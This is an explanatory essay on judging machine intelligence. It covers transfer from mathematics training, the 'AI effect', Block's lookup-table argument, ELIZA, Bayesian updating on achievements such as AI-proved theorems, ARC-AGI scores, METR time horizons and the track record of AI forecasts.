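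If this holds outside mathematics, training on proofs should help most with work that uses similar reasoning. There is some evidence that it helps less with other work. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small model's mathematics score rose by about 20 points whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, but that its logic and puzzle scores hardly improved unless it trained on those tasks. Training on other subjects may therefore help a model's mathematics more than training on mathematics helps its other work.

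These gains still look large compared with those in the experiments with children, where music lessons improved unrelated skills hardly any more than another new activity did. But the children could already work through a problem before answering. Most of the models had learned mainly to predict text, and part of what they gained from mathematics was the habit of working through problems.

### Do these results apply to the strongest systems?

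The models in these training experiments had at most a few tens of billions of parameters, and many had fewer than ten billion. None was nearly as capable as the strongest systems of its time, in which transfer could plausibly be greater or smaller.

Stronger models seem to gain more from the same training. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, training on long mathematics solutions raised the coding score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 17.6 points, but raised the 8-billion-parameter version's score by only 1.9. Weaker models often copied the length of the solutions but not the checking that made them work. If this trend continues, training on mathematics should help the largest models most. But *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics made larger models worse at logic puzzles, so the trend doesn't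 hold for every task.

The strongest systems also have less to learn from the habits that carried over, because they already reason at length, check their work and answer in the required form. Whether further training in, say, number theory would improve their performance in medicine or law is a separate question from whether a model that barely reasons can learn to reason from a number game.

A company could test whether practising mathematics improves a model's other abilities by training two copies of a strong model, one on mathematics and the other on something else, with equal effort and no other differences, and then comparing them on subjects neither had practised. The experiment would be expensive, and outsiders can't run it because they lack the models and training material. Companies usually train their models on many subjects at once, so even a steady rise in all the scores wouldn't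 show how much of it came from mathematics.

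## When people stop calling a solved task intelligent, are they making a mistake?

Benchmarks can measure what a system does, but people still have to decide which of its abilities count as intelligence. People stopped counting arithmetic, integration and chess as signs of intelligence after machines mastered them, a pattern computer scientists call the AI effect. They may have a good reason, such as finding out that a task never needed as much intelligence as they had thought, although those who complain about the effect usually think critics are changing the standard unfairly.

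### Where the complaint comes from

The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2024), in *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, collected and dated many versions of the complaint. These are some of them:

| Year in print | Wording | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | AI means problems "which we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer" | Bertram Raphael |
| 1979 | After each success, critics deny that it took any thought | Pamela McCorduck |
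| 1979 | "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" | Larry Tesler |
| 1982 | "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" | Anonymous |
| 2011 | "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" | John McCarthy |
| 2017 | "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" | Larry Tesler |

Tesler, a computer scientist who worked at Xerox's research centre in California, appears twice because Hofstadter misquoted him in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler recalled that he had said "intelligence", not "artificial intelligence", in about 1970. Kasparov printed the correct version in 2017. The evidence for McCarthy's line is also late. It first appeared in *John McCarthy*, an obituary in which Meyer remembered hearing him say it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said something similar in 2002, that people often regard a system as "just computation" once they understand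 it.

These sayings are about different things, and McCarthy's is about what people call AI. Meyer's example is garbage collection, the automatic freeing of memory a program no longer needs, which was once advanced AI and now keeps phones from freezing. Hardly anyone can have thought that garbage collection showed a machine had a mind, so nobody needed to change their view of intelligence when people stopped calling it AI. Symbolic algebra stopped being called AI partly because its researchers found jobs and colleagues outside the field.

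Tesler thought that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

In the anonymous version from 1982, people stop calling a task intelligent once they understand how a machine does it, rather than once a machine succeeds at it. Turing had made that point in 1948. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes him as writing that whether we consider something intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person might think a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, did not. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people as the interrogators in his test, since experts would be too ready to explain the machine's intelligence away.

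### What the experiments found

In 2023 the psychologists Santoro and Monin published five studies, with 5,111 participants in all, on how news about AI affects people's idea of human nature. They listed 20 human attributes: ten that AI seemed to share, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as humour, morality and relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human.

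Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin got the same result when they merely told people that AI was improving. They called this the AI effect, but it differs from what Tesler and McCorduck had complained about. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the researchers had also expected people to downgrade the shared attributes, but they didn't. Logic became less important only relative to the attributes whose ratings had risen.

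The experiments also don't show that people felt threatened. Someone who has just read about bats and is then asked what is essential to being a bird may well stress feathers more than wings, without feeling defensive about birds. And being human isn't the same as being intelligent, so a person could consider love more essential to humanity and still think a chess program clever. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they wondered whether regular users would still react this way.

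The evidence of defensiveness is better for music. The review *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes two experiments, with 50 and 372 people, in which everyone heard the same music but some believed that AI had made it. Those people liked it less and found it less moving, and the difference was larger among listeners who considered creativity uniquely human. But listeners may reasonably care whether a piece expresses somebody's feelings, as Jefferson did about sonnets, and enjoying music is not a judgement about the composer's intelligence.

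People also seem to expect little of AI as an artist. *Generative Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Social Referent* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) found that people felt more confident in their own creative ability after seeing jokes, stories, poems or pictures they believed were by AI than after seeing work they believed was by another person. That would make sense if they thought AI was easier to beat.

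In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, including AI systems, on qualities of mind. They rated the AI systems' agency, which includes planning and acting, above that of inanimate objects but below that of ants. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Unlike ChatGPT, ants can't write essays, so these people can't have been judging agency by how hard a task would be for a person. Perhaps they were judging whether the system wanted anything or acted on its own, which chatbots of that time mostly didn't.

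None of these studies followed the same people before and after a machine mastered a task they had considered a sign of intelligence. Such a study would test the AI effect directly.

### A shell game, or a lesson?

In September 2026, after the Navier–Stokes result, Aaronson complained of a "neverending shell game". He imagined a critic who once denied that AI could solve Millennium Problems, and who now says that of course it can and no one ever denied it. The critic promises to reconsider when AI does some further thing, but won't reconsider then either. To stay honest, Aaronson suggested imagining that the news of the previous few weeks had been sent back twenty years. He asked whether he would have agreed then that it looked like the start of a runaway growth in machine intelligence. Since he would have, he thought he had no right to change his mind.

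This method is good at revealing what someone used to believe, but the earlier belief may have been wrong. If Kasparov had heard in 1989 about Deep Blue's future victory, he would have concluded that computers could write the best plays. That would have been consistent with his beliefs at the time, but mistaken. By 1997 he had learned what a champion chess computer is actually like.

A complaint about changing standards is also fair only if particular people changed theirs. Gonçalves points out that Turing was happy to use chess as a first test of machine intelligence, and turned to conversation partly because critics such as Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi demanded mastery of language. They dismissed chess because it followed rules, and they did so in 1949, when no machine could play a decent game. Anyone who gave that reason in 1949 and again in 1997 had not changed their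 standard. The critics McCorduck describes may have been different people each time.

On the more charitable reading, people who revise their standards are learning what a task requires. Bailey, in *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, argues that people expected a chess champion to need general intelligence because human players use many abilities to play. When a narrow system won without those abilities, people learned that chess didn't require them. Bailey also concludes that we can stop worrying about a superintelligence, but that doesn't follow, because a narrow system's success at chess isn't evidence about whether somebody will build a general one.

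People who stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine solves it can have reasons other than wanting to exclude machines. For example, people who score high on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test, also tend to be good at solving unfamiliar problems in general. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes a program that did well on such puzzles after its designers had picked out the relevant features by hand and translated the puzzles into a form the computer could use. Much of the intelligence was therefore the designers'. We can say this without denying that machines could be intelligent, because the evidence that the test measures general ability is about people.

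People may also come to value a skill less without changing their minds about whether it takes intelligence. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) notes that people have valued perfect arithmetic less in each other since calculators made it easy. An employer may stop caring whether a clerk can add in her head but still believe that adding takes thought.

### Block's table of conversations

Much of the disagreement is about whether it matters how a machine gets its results. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that it does. He was attacking the idea, which many people took from Turing's test, that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

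In Block's thought experiment, a large team lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side's remarks all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. The list is stored in a machine. When you type a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After your next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. It would seem to remember what you told it half an hour ago, because every conversation it picks from includes what you said then.

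Block's imagined machine could talk sensibly for an hour about anything, but only by looking up its replies. If it made a good pun, one of the programmers had already thought of it. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". It follows that a machine can behave exactly like an intelligent being without being intelligent, so the process inside must matter.

Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's move on the other board. The two games are identical, so even a beginner would always score one point out of two, from either two draws or a win and a loss. Once we know his method, we no longer think his moves show any skill.

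One objection is that any machine's intelligence could be credited to the people who built it. Block replied that if people built general methods of learning and solving problems into a machine, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents raised us. Another objection is that Block was prejudiced against minds unlike ours. He denied this. His argument ruled out only one kind of process, and he said that we should accept Martians as intelligent if they traded with us and wrote for our journals, even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

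The objection from size is more interesting. Block took an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible strings to consider, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair answer to the definition. But it also means that no real machine works like this, so one that really could answer anything sensibly for an hour would have to be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations.

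The philosopher Daniel Dennett therefore suggested also requiring the machine to respond sensibly without its search growing exponentially. Newell and Simon had said that avoiding such growth was the task of intelligence. Block replied that this conceded his point, since the new condition is about the machine's internal process. He also doubted that the condition would work, because human minds may only delay exponential growth for long enough, as alpha-beta pruning does in chess.

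Turing might have agreed with some of this. In a 1951 talk that Gonçalves quotes, Turing warned against choosing a machine's lessons so that they automatically built a structure its teachers had planned. He called that "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

Real machines have sometimes worked like Block's. Deep Blue retrieved its winning knight sacrifice from a library of openings, much as Block's machine retrieves its puns from a table, but it calculated most of its other moves. Claude can't have looked up a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. Block's argument gives us a reason to ask how a machine reached its answer, but it doesn't show that a method is unintelligent just because it differs from ours.

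### The opposite mistake

People can also credit a machine with far more intelligence than it has. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in about 200 lines of code, according to Block. ELIZA looked for key words, which Weizenbaum had ranked. If you typed that your father was afraid of everybody, it picked "father" over "everybody" and asked what else came to mind when you thought of your father. It swapped "you" and "me" to turn statements into questions. It also stored sentences containing "my", such as one about your boyfriend, and could return to them when a later remark had no key word.

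Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to his program ELIZA in private. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) defines the ELIZA effect as the tendency to attribute human characteristics, such as intelligence or consciousness, to AI systems that mimic human expression or behaviour well enough. Gonçalves calls the AI effect its conceptual dual, because the ELIZA effect leads people to see too much in a machine, while the AI effect leads them to see too little.

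The story about the secretary is weak evidence that she was fooled. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam thought he had missed the point, and that the secretary simply needed somewhere to express her feelings. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions that would confuse ELIZA to keep up the illusion, so they must have suspected that it was one. Block noted that ELIZA rarely fooled anyone for long if they set out to explore its abilities.

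A machine's emotional skills seem to encourage the mistake. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people attribute a more humanlike mind to machines with social and emotional abilities, and then judge real people to be less human. This result is nearly the reverse of what Santoro and Monin found. The effect weakened when the machine had abilities no person could have, and people saw a contrast with humans instead of a likeness.

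Formal proofs offer some protection against being misled by persuasive conversation. The proof checker Lean would have rejected any false step from a program such as ELIZA, however convincing its replies were. But a modern language model can produce both a proof and a friendly explanation of it, and Lean checks only the proof. How well the model seems to understand its own work needs a separate test, perhaps a changed version of the problem.

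### Telling a fair revision from an excuse

When someone stops counting a task as a sign of intelligence, it helps to ask whether they had named the task beforehand. Only a person who once said that chess needed a general mind has a change of view to explain. Some critics have avoided the problem by naming no task. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine*, by a self-described critic, argues from Lovelace's remark that computers do whatever we know how to order them to do, so their feats never show that they think. This position is consistent, but no achievement could count against it. It also fits badly with AlphaGo's move 37, which the program's developers had not told it to play.

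People should also have a reason beyond the machine's success for no longer calling a task intelligent. Someone who argues that a task can't take intelligence because a machine did it is assuming that machines have none, which is the point in dispute. A better reason is that Deep Blue won at chess but can't tell you what checkmate is, because anyone could have checked that regardless of who won the match.

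Finally, a reason to stop calling a solved task intelligent should not also imply that people aren't intelligent. Monin told Simmons that each advance is dismissed as "just mimicry and pattern matching", though people also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts. The objection "we know how it works" fails too, because we would still call people intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain.

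The decision to stop calling arithmetic intelligent is fairly easy to defend. Few people had claimed that a machine that did sums would have a mind, so there was little to retract. The reasons for thinking less of calculation came from human examples, such as Prony's workers and the prodigies, and mostly predated the spread of reliable machines.

Kasparov and Hofstadter had said in advance what a machine's victory at chess would show, so they needed a good reason to change their minds. They had one, because Deep Blue had no other abilities. The same objection doesn't apply to human champions, who can also talk about poetry. People were therefore right to stop treating a champion's skill at chess as proof of a general mind.

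The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss, because people had named it as a test beforehand. Chess programs could be dismissed because they could do nothing else, but a language model has many other abilities. Some of the other reasons for dismissing it fail too. Unless someone finds an easy proof, the machine's success is the only evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. If Alpöge's help disqualified the machine, similar help would disqualify people.

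A better reason is that a program can check a proof, so the methods that produced this one may not work where nothing can check the answer. Narayanan distinguished closed problems with fixed rules from open ones in January 2026, ten months before the proof, and Tao had separated cleverness from general intelligence even earlier, so neither was inventing an excuse afterwards. This reason doesn't disqualify people, because we can watch them handle work that no program can check.

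It also matters what people had said the proof would be a sign of. Sutherland and Aaronson's colleagues named signs of danger, and a machine could be dangerous without being able to do everything a person can. Someone who agreed with them can still deny that the proof shows general intelligence, but needs a separate reason to say now that there is nothing to worry about.

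## How much should a new achievement change an estimate of progress toward AGI?

A machine's new achievement may make it more likely that the machine is generally intelligent, so we don't have to choose between calling it intelligent and explaining the feat away. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change. It also shows where Kasparov and Hofstadter went wrong about chess.

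### Chess by Bayes' rule

Suppose that before a new chess computer plays the world champion, you think there is a 5% chance that it is generally intelligent. You also think that a generally intelligent computer would have a 90% chance of winning, and a narrow one a 5% chance. The computer then wins.

Imagine 2,000 such computers. By your own estimates, 100 are general, and 90 of those win. The other 1,900 are narrow, and 95 of those win. So 90 of the 185 winners are general, which is about 49%. As a formula,

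P(general, given a win) = (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

One match raises your estimate from 5% to nearly 50%. Now suppose you know that a fast enough machine can play like a champion by searching through moves, so you give a narrow computer an 80% chance of winning instead. Then 1,520 of the 1,900 narrow computers win, and only 90 of the 1,610 winners are general. Your estimate rises from 5% to about 5.6%.

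The two cases differ only in the chance that a narrow system succeeds. Hofstadter in effect set that chance near zero when he guessed in 1979 that a champion chess program would have to be generally intelligent, and the rest of his reasoning was sound. AI researchers later made the same assumption about other tasks, such as recognising objects in pictures and translating between languages, which they called "AI-complete" because they thought only a general intelligence could do them.

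Even before 1997, people could have corrected their estimate of how strongly a win at chess would indicate general intelligence, because faster computers had been making the same chess programs stronger for years. After Deep Blue won its match that year, no calculation was needed to see that a machine could win without general intelligence, because Deep Blue had no other ability.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. The win multiplies them by the ratio of the two chances of winning, which is 90 ÷ 5 = 18 in the first case and 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125 in the second. If the two chances are equal, the win is no evidence about whether the machine is general, however astonishing it is.

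### What is the number for the proofs of 2026?

Language models trained on many subjects produced the proofs of 2026, so the alternative to AGI is now better described as a model that knows something about nearly everything than as a narrow system. This model excels where a program can check its answers but is much less reliable elsewhere. The table starts from the same 5% estimate that a model is an AGI and gives the new estimate after the model proves the Riemann hypothesis.

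| Chance that a model short of AGI finds the proof | New estimate, if an AGI had a 90% chance | New estimate, if an AGI had a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 61% |
| 5% | 49% | 24% |
| 20% | 19% | 7% |
| 50% | 9% | 3% |
| 80% | 6% | 2% |

An AGI need not be brilliant at mathematics, and the last column allows for this. The proof lowers the estimate in that column's bottom rows. If a specialist in checkable problems is more likely than an all-rounder to find the proof, then finding it is evidence that the system is a specialist.

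In 2024 most people would have chosen one of the top rows, but the evidence since then supports the lower ones. In October 2026 a model solved hundreds of open problems, mostly from a single prompt, while the best models were still misreading pictures that almost anyone can read. Models can evidently do research mathematics without being able to do everything else, so 50% looks more reasonable than 5%, and the proof alone should do little to persuade anyone that Claude is an AGI. Someone who thinks that skill at mathematics carries over strongly to other work would choose a lower number, though the training experiments only partly support that view.

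As with chess, the reason for choosing a lower row has to come from other facts about such systems, not from the success itself.

An achievement can change an estimate of how far off AGI is even if the system behind it is not an AGI. The proof came years earlier than nearly everyone expected. Either the methods are improving faster than people thought, or famous problems are easier than they looked. If the methods are improving faster, AGI may well be closer too.

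### What to ask about a new result

How much a new result should change the estimate depends partly on how people built the system and what they supplied along the way. If they wrote in methods for that one task, as they did for Deep Blue and SAINT, the result should change the estimate less, because a narrow system was always likely to achieve it. The same reasoning applies if people supplied part of the solution, such as the quantities that BACON compared or Alpöge's plan for the Riemann proof.

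The cost matters because a large budget can pay for many attempts. Repeated attempts could explain more of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which used roughly $15 million of computing, than of a proof that costs a few dollars. But computing gets cheaper, so a high price today is little reason to expect a similar result to be as expensive next year.

It also matters whether people had named the result as a sign beforehand, and of what. But it matters most whether the same system can do other things without any changes. In July 2026 OpenAI found that one of its models apparently couldn't.

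### Chollet's measure

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but did badly at a set of simple puzzle games.

The games are the third version of a test by the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or practice. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form, its score on each task is

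how much it had to work out for itself ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a wide range of tasks. A person who plays ten games of chess a day for twenty years plays 73,000 games. AlphaZero played tens of millions, so at equal skill it would score far lower than the person. Deep Blue hardly practised at all, but people had given it nearly everything it knew about chess, so it would score low too.

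Nobody can calculate this fraction for a language model, because nobody knows how to add up what it learned from a large part of the internet. Chollet's tests, called ARC-AGI, are meant to keep the bottom of the fraction roughly equal for everyone. They require only knowledge that small children have, such as how to count or tell objects apart, and the organisers keep the final puzzles secret so that nobody can practise on them. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

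ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games that have no instructions. Players have to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first of six levels. OpenAI then let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and condense it when it grew too long. The model's overall score tripled, and it finished all six levels of that game. A person who couldn't remember the last move would also have done badly, so the earlier low score reflected the set-up more than the model's ability to learn.

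The next model did much better. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, at a cost of $26,000. When it could keep its reasoning, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote out the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. In the standard set-up, thinking harder saved money because Astra finished in fewer moves, whereas a run at medium effort cost $48,000.

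The older grid puzzles are nearly solved as well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 competition, where programs must run offline on limited hardware. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. It searches for short programs that turn one grid into the other, and its designers built in detectors for the kinds of pattern that the puzzles use. A score of 13% is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence, but nobody has got near 90% with this method.

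Human engineering can also contribute a good deal to high scores. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built an entry around a freely available language model that scored 87.22% on the puzzles and 75.56% on the games, on the public leaderboards. For the puzzles, several copies of the model separately wrote and tested programs, and another copy revised their answers. For the games, the model kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. Frieder concluded that the result came from many such design choices rather than any single one. People designed these procedures, but the model still had to work out the rules of each game.

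ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra already learns these games in fewer moves than people do, but if we count its training, it has had far more experience than any person. The games are also closed worlds in which the player finds out for certain whether a level is over.

The foundation says openly that its tests measure the "residual gap" between present AI and AGI, and that it has to make them harder as AI improves, though critics might object to moving the tests. Chollet has said he would stop when it became impossible to think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, which he said in 2024 was how we would know that AGI had arrived. By that standard the gap is narrowing, since the best models get nearly all the questions in Humanity's First Exam right on a single try.

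### Measures based on work

Puzzles may leave out much of people's daily work, so other researchers test models on jobs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can finish. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. If a model finishes 90% of ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 10% of 24-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours. The model usually takes much less time than the person.

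OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. It has since grown faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

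A model with a time horizon of a week may still be unable to replace an employee for a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its standard tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score, and that the people it timed were new to each project. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic score. Models also fail some tasks consistently. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

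The figures are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the estimates of how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means a steady doubling doesn't imply steady progress in ability.

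AI looks less capable when measured on work inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied, though four months is a short time to judge a trend.

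Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of METR's new tasks asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. On the design task, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

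The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests complete freelance jobs instead. Its 240 projects include architectural drawings, animations and video games. Freelancers had already been paid to do each one, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. At the launch, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. That figure predates most of the models in this section. It also contradicts METR's results less than it seems to, because the projects had taken freelancers well over twenty hours on average, while the best models at the time had horizons of only a few hours, even on software.

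### Mistakes in both directions

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, warned against assuming that a good start means the rest will follow. Dreyfus took up the warning and called the mistake the first-step fallacy. People who commit it imagine a continuous path to AI, on which every improvement, however small, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared them to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be on its way to the Moon.

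Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists a version of this as the first of four fallacies. The second is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines. The third is being misled by words such as "understand" and "learn", which researchers use to describe their programs and which make the programs sound more human than they are. The fourth is treating intelligence as something that happens only in the brain and needs no body. Her case against the second has held up well, but her case against the fourth looks weaker now that language models have picked up so much everyday knowledge without bodies.

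A monkey climbing a tree toward the moon does get higher. The mistake is to assume that it can keep climbing, so the reasoning is a fallacy only if the method has a limit, as the tree has a top. Bar-Hillel thought he had found such a limit in machine translation. He argued that to translate "The box was in the pen", a translator has to know that a box can fit into a child's playpen but not into a writing pen, and that no program could hold all the knowledge of that kind that it would need. He was right about the programs of 1960, but language models now translate the sentence easily because they have acquired that sort of knowledge.

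Over the past two years, more people seem to have wrongly expected AI progress to level off than wrongly expected it to continue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts made over 18 months. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Problems until about 2054.

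Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that at the end of 2026 models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, but they had reached 94% by September. He explains that he had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new ideas.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon of any AI model would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within two months, a new model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, though it could have been anywhere from 5 to 66, and she thought her forecast was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

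People who make bold public predictions tend to err the other way, expecting too much of AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the most prominent predictions, five of which had come due by August. Four were wrong. AI had not made radiologists obsolete, written 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025 or joined the workforce as independent agents that year. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, was correct. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't tell us much about forecasters in general, but it is striking that the one about mathematics came true.

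In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI overtakes people at nearly everything within about three years. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they predicted, and later raised the estimate to 75%. They overestimated the pace but were still closer than most of their critics.

Experts have not always been too optimistic. Simon's ten-year predictions are famous, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Almost all expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years, and their estimates split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and longer.

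Todd's forecasters underestimated how well models would score on benchmarks and how much AI companies would earn. But most of them expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Forecasters today should probably expect models to do well on benchmarks with checkable answers sooner than seems reasonable, but should want separate evidence before predicting the same for work that needs judgement.

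### Is AGI already here?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current models are generally intelligent by any fair standard. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reprints an argument that starts from Turing's test. In March 2025, people who exchanged messages with GPT-4.5 and with a human took the model for the human 73% of the time. The other evidence includes a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, help with proving theorems, scientific hypotheses that experiments confirmed, and answers to doctoral exam problems. The argument assumes that people have general intelligence in different degrees, so a machine need not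 be perfect or excel at everything to qualify. It also criticises sceptics who, each time AI succeeds at something they said it would fail at, predict that it will fail at the next thing.

A long list of achievements is better evidence than one, because no narrow system could produce it, but how much better depends on whether the achievements are independent. Suppose that five achievements are each twice as likely from an AGI as from a model short of it. If they are independent, they multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, and a 5% estimate becomes 63%. If all five depend on one strength, such as solving problems whose answers a program can check, they count for little more than one achievement, and the estimate rises only to about 10%. Hundreds of new theorems therefore count for less than hundreds of independent achievements would. Olympiad problems, theorems and exam questions probably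 depend on many of the same strengths, while a convincing conversation depends more on other ones.

A blogger's reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objected that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. The difference matters because AGI is a stricter standard, covering most of the mental tasks people can do. The best models of 2026 have a strong claim to general intelligence, since they write, program, prove theorems and learn new games in fewer moves than most people. But a model that can't yet design a useful test for METR, or do a week of ordinary office work as reliably as it completes benchmarks, probably doesn't meet the standard for AGI.

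The reply also objected to the question itself, and Bayes' rule gives a reason to agree. Someone who already accepts that the models are generally intelligent in the looser sense would learn nothing more about that if a model settled the Riemann hypothesis. Seeing a model do a person's job for a month would be stronger evidence of general intelligence in the stricter sense.
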